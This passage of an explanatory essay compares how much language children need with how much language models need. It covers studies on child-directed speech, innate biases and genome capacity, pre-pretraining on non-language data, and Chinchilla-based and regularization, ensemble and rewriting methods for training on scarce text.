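Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, tested this by training GPT-2 on five kinds of text, with 29 million words of each. The grammar test, Zorro, uses minimal pairs. The last column measures how closely the model's word similarity scores agree with people's judgments, with 1 being perfect agreement.

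| Training text | Grammar (%) | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations with children | 78 | 0.24 |
| Conversations with children invented by GPT-4 | 78 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 78 | 0.32 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81 | 0.38 |
| The BabyLM mixture | 83 | 0.42 |

Language models trained on real conversations with children learned grammar no better than models trained on Wikipedia, and they learned word meanings worse than models trained on any of the other datasets. The order of the conversations made little difference. Models scored 76% when they trained on speech to the youngest children first, 78% in the reverse order and 77% in random order. Feng and colleagues conclude that children's advantage comes from how they learn rather than from better data, and suggest that interaction may be part of it.

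*Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on speech to children with models trained on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in English, French and German. Each model's training text had between 2 and 4 million words, depending on the language. The test was whether models matched verbs to singular and plural subjects. Even with test words chosen to suit the speech to children, the models trained on Wikipedia scored 8 to 10 points higher in all three languages.

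On one English test, GPT-2 did better after training on speech to children (76%) than after training on Wikipedia (69%). Some of that difference came from questions, which make up 40% of what adults say to children in the English recordings and are rare in Wikipedia. Padovani and colleagues suspect that the repetition in speech to children lets a model memorize phrases instead of learning a general rule.

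Verbs seemed to be an exception, because earlier work had found that speech to children was especially good for learning verb meanings. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, shuffled the words within each sentence and checked how well models could still tell which verb fitted. Models trained on speech to children did better than those trained on written text, but so did models trained on adults talking to each other. The advantage may therefore come from spoken language in general.

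All these experiments used transcripts, which leave out the sound of speech, possibly the part most useful to a baby. *BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a 1985 experiment in which four-month-olds preferred listening to speech addressed to infants. Later work found that infants could divide this speech into words more easily. Text models get words already divided, so speech to children might help children most with a problem that these models don't have.

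### Taking part

Children also get responses to what they do, which a transcript cannot give. Caroline Rowland and colleagues argue that children learn language quickly because of how they learn, not how much they hear (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, *Brains over Bots*, 2025). Children crawl towards a new toy, put it in their mouths, point at it and get a reply. Each new skill, such as walking, gives them new things to ask about.

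Choosing what to learn next can in principle greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose a child wants to know where green ends and blue begins in a row of 1,000 shades. If the child can point to the middle shade and ask its name, the answer rules out half of the row. Repeating this finds the boundary after about ten questions, because $2^{10} \approx 1{,}000$. A listener who hears the names of shades in random order would need on the order of 1,000 names to locate it as precisely. Most of language can't be arranged in a row like this, and toddlers choose only some of what they hear, so the real saving must be smaller, though by an unknown amount.

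Rowland and colleagues use evidence from several fields to propose a framework, but they don't measure how many words interaction saves. The evidence from blind children also limits what some parts of the framework can explain. Lin and colleagues list gaze and pointing among the cues their models lacked, but blind children can't see those cues either, and they still learn language. Blind children do have conversation and touch, so their success doesn't show that interaction in general is unimportant.

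A good test would need at least three copies of the same untrained learner. The first could move around a real or simulated home, handle things, ask questions and get answers. The second would receive an exact recording of everything the first saw and heard. The third would get the same number of words from a household where nobody was responding to a learner. If the second learned more than the third, interaction would have produced better data. If the first also learned more than the second, it would matter that the replies fitted the learner's gaps and mistakes.

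The researchers would then have to measure how many words each copy needed to reach the same level:

$$\frac{n_{\text{passive}}(p)}{n_{\text{active}}(p)}$$

A ratio of 2 would interest psychologists but would explain little of a hundredfold gap. Researchers can't measure this ratio from existing recordings, because the child in the video has already decided where to look and a model can't get the parents to repeat something.

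A person would also have to play the parent, at least in part, because a learner taught by a language model might benefit from the trillions of tokens that model was trained on. BabyLM's teacher track had this problem. Its student models also had only text, whereas a parent can hand a child the cup the child has just pointed at.

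## Does evolution give children a head start?

Evolution probably helps children learn language, but nobody has measured how much less speech they need as a result. The human genome is far too small to hold a trained model's parameters, though it has ample room for biases that speed up learning. Researchers have given models simple biases before training them on text, which reduced the amount of text the models needed by at most about 40%. But for some abilities, models need at least a hundred times as much language as people do.

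According to the argument from evolution, a newborn has a head start over an untrained model. The model's parameters begin as random numbers, while natural selection has been shaping brains for hundreds of millions of years. If that counts as a kind of pretraining, much of a model's training data only makes up for the lack of that evolutionary history.

Evolution could have supplied several kinds of help:

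- **Innate knowledge.** The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants have "core knowledge" of objects, people, number and space, such as that one solid object can't pass through another. Chomsky's universal grammar, a set of principles that all human languages follow, would also be innate knowledge.
- **Innate architecture and learning rules.** Genes influence how brain cells connect and how experience changes those connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that animals learn quickly mainly because they are born with highly structured wiring.
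- **Innate drives.** A language model has one goal in pretraining, to predict the next token. A child has many, including food, comfort, novelty and other people's attention, and they affect what the child learns about. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has argued that such goals were a more important product of evolution than the brain's other settings, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay.

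### A video game without familiar cues

Prior knowledge helps people learn faster. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) had people play a simple game with platforms, ladders, spikes and a key. They also made versions that looked different but posed the same underlying problem. Some versions replaced the recognizable objects with plain blocks, or used a patterned background to hide which surfaces a player could stand on. Another turned the game on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways.

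Most people finished the original game in under two minutes. When the researchers hid the main visual cues all at once, players took more than 20 minutes. They explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorizing moves. Hiding what the objects were hardly affected a program learning a similar game from scratch, because it had started with no information about what objects such as ladders are for.

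The players' advantage could have come from evolution, childhood experience or other games. Keys and ladders are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. An expectation that things fall could be inborn, or a baby could learn it by dropping spoons. Because the players were adults, the experiment removed inborn and learned knowledge together. To separate them, researchers would have to control everything a learner sees from birth, which they can do with newly hatched chicks but not with children.

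### What fits in a genome

There is a limit to how much evolution can pass on through DNA. Each of the four DNA letters carries two bits, and the human genome has about 3 billion letters:

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 750 \text{ megabytes}$$

The Dwarkesh Podcast essay raises this limit as an objection to the argument from evolution. It gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, counting one byte for each letter. Each letter needs only two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes, which makes the objection stronger. Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times the size of the genome. Frontier models would take up 10 terabytes if they have about 5 trillion parameters, which is the essay's guess.

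Most of the genome's 750 megabytes can't be instructions for the brain. Only 1% to 2% of the genome, or 7.5 to 15 megabytes, codes for proteins. Some of the rest controls when and where cells make those proteins, but the genome also has to contain instructions for the liver, the skeleton and every other part of the body.

A newborn can't inherit the equivalent of a trained model's parameters, and evolution couldn't have stored a large number of facts in the genome either. Even if the whole genome were compressed English text, it would hold only about 1.25 billion words, compared with 23 trillion in a corpus of 30 trillion tokens.

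The objection is much weaker against biases, because a very short instruction can greatly reduce what a learner has to work out. Suppose a network has to find vertical edges anywhere in a million-pixel picture, using detectors that each look at a three-by-three patch. With a separate detector for every position, the network has about nine million parameters to learn, but its designer can reduce that number to nine by adding the instruction "use the same detector everywhere".

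*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes how researchers compressed a trained network's connections into a much smaller artificial "genome", then used it to build a new network that could do the same task without any training. Some networks could be compressed by several orders of magnitude and still perform nearly as well as the fully trained original. Animals also inherit quite specific abilities and fears. Spiders can build webs and rats fear the smell of foxes without learning to.

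### How much of a language could be inborn?

Knowledge of a language may take up surprisingly little space. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* that an English-speaking adult has learned about 1.5 megabytes of information about the language.

| Kind of knowledge | Best estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
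| Speech sounds | 750 | 375–1,500 |
| The sounds that make up each word | 400,000 | 200,000–640,000 |
| Word meanings | 12,000,000 | 550,000–40,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 | 40,000–120,000 |
| Grammar | 697 | 134–1,394 |
| **Total** | **12.5 million** | **0.8–41 million** |

For word meanings, they assumed that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms, and that each meaning has a position in a 300-dimensional space. Specifying each position takes about one bit per dimension, which gives a total of about 12 million bits.

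For grammar, they took 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main constructions of English and counted the ways to group the words in each. "Dogs chase cats" can be grouped as "dogs" plus "chase cats" or as "dogs chase" plus "cats", so picking the right grouping takes one bit. A sentence of 11 words has 16,796 possible groupings, so picking the right one takes about 14 bits.

The grammar figure is probably too low, since it leaves out rules such as agreement and the limits on what can be turned into a question. But a grammar a hundred times larger would still take up only about 9 kilobytes. The size of the genome is therefore no argument against universal grammar. (It is no argument for it either, because a genome with room for grammar need not contain any.)

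All 1.5 megabytes would take up just 0.2% of the genome, but English vocabulary can't be inborn, because a baby of any ancestry learns whatever language the people around it use. The concepts behind the words might be. As an extreme case, Mollica and Piantadosi consider a view they associate with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that people are born with every concept they will ever have a word for. A child would then only have to match 40,000 words with 40,000 ready-made concepts:

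$$\log_2(40{,}000!) \approx 554{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

That is about 22 times less than the 12 million bits needed to learn the meanings from scratch. Evolution could hardly have supplied concepts of recent inventions such as the carburettor, so the real saving must be smaller. Still, word meanings make up 96% of the total, and Mollica and Piantadosi conclude that if any knowledge specific to language is innate, it most likely helps children learn word meanings.

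Children also encounter enough language to learn this much without inheriting any of it. By 18, a typical reader has heard and read about 260 million words. At 4.8 bits a word, that is roughly 100 times as much information as the 12.5 million bits they have learned. But much of that information is about the world rather than the language, and the calculation doesn't explain how a child finds the useful part.

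### Giving a network a preference for simple rules

If a bias can be small and still useful, researchers should be able to build one into a model and measure how much text it saves. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried this with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They wanted to give a network a preference for languages with short definitions:

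1. A program invents a formal language, choosing ones with short definitions more often.
2. A copy of the network trains on some strings from that language and takes a test on others.
3. The training program adjusts the original network's starting parameters so that a new copy would do better after the same training.
4. The process repeats 25,000 times, usually with a different language.

The finished network then learned 56 formal languages that were new to it. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many examples to do as well.

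The advantage almost disappeared with English. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on the 8.5 million words of speech to children that Yedetore and colleagues had used. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The network with the built-in preference scored 19.67 and the ordinary one scored 19.75. With half as much text, the scores were 22.7 and 23.4.

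Doubling the text improved the ordinary network's perplexity from 23.4 to 19.75. By that standard, the preference helped about as much as adding 13% more text to the smaller amount, but only 2% more to the larger. It helped mainly with repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". The method worked less well with transformers than with LSTMs.

Even the tenfold saving may be less impressive than it looks. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, point out that the test covered only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which also appear in training. They tested the network on a language in which every string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, it could predict where a string should end only when the string had up to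 38 of each letter. A learner that had found the rule could do this for any length. The network also got worse with longer training, as it began to memorize its examples.

Well and colleagues conclude that the method gives the network a good starting point rather than a lasting preference for simple rules. That objection matters less for the argument from evolution than for McCoy and Griffiths's theory, because a good starting point is also a head start.

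The benefit may come from a few simple mechanisms. Goodale and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that preparing a network on one formal language could help as much as preparing it on 5,000, as long as that language led the network to develop a useful mechanism, such as a way to count. A genome might well be able to specify mechanisms that simple.

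### Brackets, automata and piano music

A simpler method is to train a model on something other than language before training it on text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained models on strings of brackets. Every bracket had to close, but pairs could cross, as in ([)]. To predict the next bracket, a model has to remember which ones are still open, much as a reader of "the dogs that chased the cat" has to remember that the next verb must be plural.

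A model with a billion parameters, trained first on 30 million tokens of brackets, needed 1.07 billion tokens of web text to reach the loss it otherwise reached after 1.63 billion. That is 33% fewer tokens in total, counting the brackets. In smaller models, starting with brackets also improved scores on the BLiMP grammar test, while starting with extra web text did not. Starting with random strings or too many brackets made the later loss worse.

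In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of grids made of coloured cells. At each step, a rule updates every cell according to the colours around it. Each sequence follows a different, randomly chosen rule. To predict the next grid, a model must therefore work out the rule from the earlier grids, which is a form of in-context learning.

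Models with up to 3 billion parameters trained on 164 million tokens of these grids before training on web text, mathematics or code. They reached the usual loss with 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens in total, and the advantage was larger for the bigger model. The first half of an induction head's job is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and models trained on the grids had 22 times as many parts that do this as untrained models. Some of the machinery for in-context learning can therefore develop before a model trains on any text.

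However, the savings in training text may not lead to better language skills. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) first trained models on piano music, artificial grammars, cellular automata, protein sequences or random numbers, and then on BabyLM text in English, Dutch and Chinese. The best starting materials, such as music or artificial grammars, cut the tokens needed to reach a given loss to about 60% of the usual number. But none of the materials reliably improved scores on the language tests, where the differences were around one percentage point.

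Veitsman and colleagues got better results by starting with English Wikipedia than with any of these materials, but in Lee's experiments, starting with the grids worked better than starting with even ten times as much web text. The amount of text that followed may explain the difference. Wikipedia added a lot of new language to Veitsman and colleagues' small corpus, while Lee and colleagues had billions of tokens of text to follow, so starting with more text would have added little.

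### How much of the gap this explains

The table shows the factor by which each head start reduced the training data needed. The figures for McCoy and Griffiths are rough estimates based on perplexity.

| What the model learned first | Study | Saving (factor) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal languages with short definitions | McCoy and Griffiths | 1.02 to 1.13 |
| Brackets | Hu and colleagues | 1.5 |
| Cellular automata | Lee and colleagues | 1.3 to 1.6 |
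| Piano music or artificial grammars | Veitsman and colleagues | 1.7 |

Hu and colleagues begin by saying that models need five to six orders of magnitude more data than people, but the saving they report is about a sixth of one order of magnitude. These savings are small even compared with the much narrower gaps in particular abilities, such as the factor of 60 to 110 for learning a task from instructions or examples. The largest saving would reduce a hundredfold gap to about sixtyfold. Closing the gap would take nine savings of that size whose effects multiplied, and nobody has shown that the effects of even two of them multiply.

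Evolution may have produced much better biases than these, because researchers have tried only a handful of materials, while natural selection has acted on brains for as long as they have existed. The experiments also mostly taught models about patterns and structure, but grammar makes up less than 0.01 per cent of Mollica and Piantadosi's total. None gave a model anything like Spelke's core knowledge of objects and people, which might help much more with word meanings. The experiments didn't test innate drives either. A drive such as curiosity can help only a learner that chooses what to look at or ask about, and these models couldn't choose what they read.

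## How far can larger models and better training cut the need for data?

According to the best-known formula for how models improve, an infinitely large model would need about a seventh or an eighth as much text as a standard one. In small experiments, better training methods have cut the text needed to as little as about a thirteenth. Models often need around a hundred times as much language as people do to learn a particular ability. Larger models and better training together might close much of that gap, but probably not all of it.

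### Synapses and parameters

A popular explanation for the gap is that the brain is bigger than any model. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times as large. Larger models learn more from each token, so the brain's size should help people at least a little.

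Nobody knows how many parameters one synapse is equivalent to. In 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues found that a network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single nerve cell, so counting synapses may understate what the brain can do. But much of a cell's detailed behaviour may contribute nothing to thought, and large parts of the brain deal with sight and movement, not language.

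In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) gives size a bigger role. Gwern proposes that brains generalize well because they are far too large for the small amount of varied data they learn from, and because large changes during learning push them towards general solutions instead of memorized ones. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely" to be right.

### The Chinchilla formula

When DeepMind developed Chinchilla in 2022, its researchers trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

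$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

- $L$ is the model's loss, $N$ its number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens it was trained on.
- $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word.
- $A/N^a$ is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- $B/D^b$ is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of text.

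$A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are constants, and $a$ and $b$ determine how quickly the extra loss shrinks as the model or the corpus grows. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the results from a published chart and found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected constants fit the results better.

| | $E$ | $A$ | $a$ | $B$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
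| Original | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 |
| Corrected | 1.82 | 482 | 0.35 | 2,085 | 0.37 |

The formula adds the two kinds of extra loss, so a bigger model can remove only the part that comes from limited model size. This limits how much it can reduce the need for training text.

To calculate the limit, start with a compute-optimal model, one whose developer has divided a fixed amount of computing between parameters and text so as to get the lowest loss. Computing is proportional to $N \times D$, so making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less text. At the best division, this trade leaves the loss unchanged:

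$$a\,\frac{A}{N^a} = b\,\frac{B}{D^b} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{A}{N^a} = \frac{b}{a} \cdot \frac{B}{D^b}$$

Now let the model grow without limit while reducing the text to a smaller amount $D'$ that keeps the loss the same. The size term disappears, so the text term has to grow to equal the two old terms together:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^b} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

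This gives 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay puts the limit at "a factor of ~10", which is slightly high but close. Most of the saving comes from the first increases in model size.

| Increase in model size | Reduction in text, original constants | Reduction in text, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 20 times | 4.5 | 4.1 |
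| 100 times | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| No limit | 8.5 | 7.1 |

The brain's twentyfold advantage would therefore amount to only about a factor of four. By the corrected formula, a model with 100 trillion parameters trained on the 304 million words that a typical 20-year-old has heard and read would predict text no better than a model with 110 million parameters trained on 2.8 billion tokens.

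### Models that are small for their corpus

The limit of seven or eight applies only to compute-optimal models, which are trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train a smaller model on more text instead, because small models are cheaper to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) says frontier models may be trained on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text.

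Increasing model size could save much more text for models trained on more than the optimal amount for their size. The largest Llama 3.1 model was trained on about twice the optimal amount, and the corrected formula limits the saving to a factor of about 11. For a model trained on 100 times the optimal amount, the limit is a factor of about 180, because most of its text only made up for its small size.

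The essay therefore underestimates how much size could contribute. It compares a limit for compute-optimal models with a human advantage based on the amount of text frontier models actually use. Even so, a 180-fold reduction would shrink a 30-trillion-token corpus to about 170 billion tokens, still some 400 times what a typical 20-year-old has heard and read.

### Can the formula be trusted at this extreme?

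DeepMind fitted the formula to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A typical 20-year-old has encountered about four tokens per million synapses. The lowest ratios in DeepMind's data were just under 0.4 tokens per parameter, about 100,000 times higher, and the formula already fits badly there. The five models with the least text per parameter had losses so much higher than expected that Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of their main fit.

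Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, looked at the same weakness in two newer sets of several hundred models. The original formula made its largest errors where model size and text were most out of proportion. They corrected much of this by raising the sum of the two terms to a power $k$:

$$L = \left(\frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}\right)^{k} + E$$

This typically cut prediction errors to between a third and two thirds of what they were. But it doesn't much increase the amount of text that a larger model can save. Two models still have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, so the earlier calculation still applies. With the constants that Videau and colleagues fitted, the limit is between 2.6 and 8.6.

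A bigger problem is that DeepMind's models saw each piece of text only once. A developer with little text and plenty of computing power would train very differently, and the formula can't predict how much that would help. Several groups have tested this directly since 2023.

### Repeating the text

The simplest way to reduce the need for data is to train on the same text several times. According to a summary in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that making up to four passes through a text is almost as good as training on the same amount of new text, but that the benefit of further passes quickly shrinks.

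*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that after enough passes, the model gets worse at predicting text it has not seen. This is called overfitting, which means the model learns details of its training text that don't apply elsewhere. Muennighoff's formula doesn't allow for overfitting because the team left out most of the models that overfitted.

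### Stronger weight decay and ensembles

Regularization methods can reduce overfitting by making it harder for a model to memorize its training text. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step. A parameter then stays large only if updates from the training text keep offsetting the shrinkage.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how much a developer could get out of 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing power. With standard settings, larger models and more passes over the text eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Increasing weight decay to as much as about 30 times its usual strength fixed this, so that every increase in model size helped.

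The researchers then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model learns somewhat different patterns from the text, so the average is better than any single model's prediction. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the researchers predicted a single infinitely large model would. When text is scarce, it can therefore be better to use extra parameters for several models than for one large one.

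| Method | Loss with 200 million tokens | Saving in text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, best size and number of passes | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

Kim and colleagues calculated the savings by comparing how much text the standard method would need to match each result. The last two rows extrapolate to sizes nobody can train. Without extrapolation, the text needed fell by a factor of 2.09 for one model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75 for five such models. These savings are in addition to any from repeating the text, because the standard method also repeats it.

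Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, since every prediction uses all its models. But the researchers also had an ensemble of eight models write new text, and trained a single small model on a mix of the new and original text. That model kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit with an eighth as many parameters.

Kim and colleagues' most dramatic figure, a 17.5-fold saving in data, comes from a different experiment, in which they gave an existing Llama model extra training in mathematics. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average, while a single model trained with the original settings on 73 billion scored 39.2%. But the original settings were poor. Adjusting the parameters after smaller batches of text alone raised a single model's score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Better settings would presumably have helped the model trained on 73 billion tokens too,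 so the true saving is probably smaller.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens, much as BERT does. Each pass through the text hides different tokens, so the model has a different set to predict each time. In 2025, Ni et al. and Prabhudesai et al. each reported that diffusion models learned more from repeated text than ordinary language models did.

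*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of this advantage disappeared when both kinds of model were trained with strong weight decay. The table gives losses for models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens.

| Kind of model | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

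(The method for calculating a diffusion model's loss can overstate it, so the last column doesn't prove that ordinary models are better.)

Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models with strong weight decay on both the original text and copies with some tokens hidden. Adding the copies still helped a little, about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

### Rewriting the corpus

Another option is to have a model write new text based on the old. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, the new text comes from a model trained on the same corpus:

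1. A program searches the corpus for pairs of documents on similar subjects.
2. A model learns to write one document of each pair when given the other.
3. The model uses documents from the corpus to write new ones, often from a different angle or in a different style.
4. A new model trains on the original and new documents together.

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so a model may learn little from the fact that two documents express the same idea. Training on pairs of such documents makes the connection explicit.

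Yang and colleagues trained models with 3 and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, much more than in the other experiments on scarce text. Having 20 times as much real text improved question answering compared with repeating the text, and their method achieved up to about 60% of that improvement. If scores rise by the same amount each time the text doubles, this is equivalent to having $20^{0.6}$, or about six, times as much text, which is a rough upper estimate. The method also used an existing program, trained on its own data, to find the similar documents.

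### Reusing the same layers

A model can also do more computation without more parameters. A recursive transformer passes each token through the same layer several times instead of through a stack of different layers.

In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) first trained standard models with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words. Larger models always fitted the training text better, but beyond a certain size some did worse on tests. The best size depended on the test. As models grew, scores on the BLiMP grammar test levelled off early, while scores on knowledge of everyday concepts often kept rising.

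When trained on about 10 million words, a recursive model, which runs its input through the same layer repeatedly, averaged 46.2% on three tests, compared with 45.1% for the best standard model. Using the layer 16 times worked best, and 32 times was slightly worse. When trained on 100 million words, a recursive model with 404 million parameters had a higher average than a standard model with 1.2 billion. Reusing layers seems to help, but only slightly, and the researchers did not estimate how much training text it saves.

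### NanoGPT Slowrun

The largest measured savings come from NanoGPT Slowrun, a public challenge set up by the AI company Q Labs. Entrants can use as much computing as they like to train a model on 100 million tokens of web text. That is about 77 million words, or what an average American child has heard by age 11 or 12.

In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens while using a tenth of the data.

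By June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, had found a more efficient way to build an ensemble. They save many versions of a model during training instead of training each one from scratch:

1. Training runs in short cycles of two passes through the text. Each cycle begins with large adjustments to the parameters and ends with small ones.
2. At the end of each cycle, the program saves a copy of the model. The large adjustments at the start of the next cycle then push the model towards a different solution.
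3. After the early cycles, the model also learns to match the probabilities that the last saved copy gave to every possible next token.
4. The program tests all the copies on text that none of them trained on, and works out how much weight to give each one's predictions.

| Method | Passes through the text | Loss | Saving in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models trained separately | 256 | 3.048 | about 10 |
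| Saved copies from two training runs | 256 | 3.003 | about 12 |
| Saved copies from five training runs | 960 | 2.987 | about 12.9 |

The saving was about 16-fold when the researchers measured it by average scores on three sets of questions about science and everyday physical tasks. That figure is less reliable than the one for loss because the best ensemble scored less than two percentage points higher than the eight separate models, and each test score has a margin of error of about one point.

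The returns also diminish, since nearly four times as many passes raised the data saving only from 12-fold to 12.9-fold. The 960 passes covered 96 billion tokens, while the standard model the ensemble matched would need a single pass through about 1.3 billion. The method therefore used about a thirteenth as much distinct text but processed about 74 times as many tokens.

### Do the savings multiply, and do they last?

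The table brings together the estimates. They can't simply be multiplied, partly because the studies compared their methods with different starting points.

| Method | Study | Saving in text | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes | Muennighoff and colleagues | almost 4 | One pass |
| Strong weight decay | Kim and colleagues | 2.1 | Repeated text, standard settings |
| Strong weight decay and an ensemble | Kim and colleagues | 3.75 | Repeated text, standard settings |
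| Hidden tokens | Xu and colleagues | 1.3 | Strong weight decay |
| Rewriting the corpus | Zitong Yang and colleagues | perhaps 6 | Repeated text |
| Saved copies in an ensemble | Mandal and colleagues | 12.9 | Standard model |

Some of the savings multiply. Repetition and Kim's ensembles would together cut the need for data by a factor of about 15, close to Slowrun's 10 to 13. Slowrun uses much the same methods, so its saving can't be multiplied by theirs again. Methods can also overlap in what they do. In the diffusion results, random hiding helped a lot with weak weight decay but only a little with strong weight decay, probably because hiding and weight decay both prevent memorizing.

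Rewriting the corpus works differently, so it might add more. If its possible sixfold saving fully multiplied with Slowrun's 12.9-fold saving, the total would be about 77-fold. Nobody has tested this combination, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* treats regularization, ensembles and first training on non-language data as competing solutions to the same data shortage.

It is also unclear whether the savings hold for much larger corpora. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that the savings will stay roughly constant beyond that. But a frontier corpus of 30 trillion tokens is about 19,000 times as large as the largest they tested. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested up to 3 billion tokens and found that reaching the lowest possible loss can take too many training steps to be practical. The steps must run one after another, so extra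 chips can speed up training only to a limited extent.

The computing required is another obstacle. Going through a 30-trillion-token corpus 960 times would take 960 times as much computing as going through it once. Kim and colleagues put the growth in computing for pretraining at fourfold a year, and at that rate a 960-fold increase would take about five years.

These doubts about scale matter less for the comparison with people, because the experiments already use roughly human amounts of text. If Slowrun's 12.9-fold saving applied in full to the abilities compared earlier, the gap would shrink from 60–110 times to 5–9 times for learning a task from instructions or examples, and from 100–430 times to 8–33 times for common sense.

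The real reduction would probably be smaller. Slowrun measured how well models predict web text, not how well they learn a new game or work out what a pronoun refers to. Some of the models in that comparison had also trained on their text many times, so they already had part of the possible saving.

The reduction in data also disappears if repeats are counted, as they are in the human totals. By that measure, Slowrun's best ensemble processed about 240 times as much language as a typical 20-year-old has encountered.

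### Better training or better text?

Until recently, developers had little reason to use less text, so past progress gives some idea of how much better training methods reduced the need for data without developers aiming for it. Patel and Han took one public training method and one public corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on the different combinations of method and corpus and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

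The oldest method was GPT-2's and the newest was OLMo 2's. The oldest corpus contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. To build the newest corpus, UltraFineWeb, developers trained a program to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

At the largest compute budget, switching from the oldest corpus to the newest cut the compute a model needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while switching from the oldest training method to the newest cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

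These are savings in computing, and the savings in text were probably smaller. If a developer splits a reduction in computing equally between a smaller model and less text, the saving in text is the square root:

$$\sqrt{3.7} \approx 1.9 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$$

By this estimate, six years of better public training methods roughly halved the amount of text a model needed. When Q Labs made saving text its goal, it achieved a tenfold saving in a few weeks, but used far more computing.

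The gain from better text is larger but less informative about how well models learn. A model trained on well-chosen pages gets more from each token, but it still learns in the same way, and someone has to collect a much larger pool of pages to choose from.

The two improvements also overlapped. If their effects had multiplied, the newest method and corpus together would have cut the computing needed by a factor of 44. The measured reduction was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Patel and Han still call the gains "mostly independent", because adding the separate effects of method and corpus accounts for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The gains can be mostly independent in their effect on scores and still overlap in how much computing they save.

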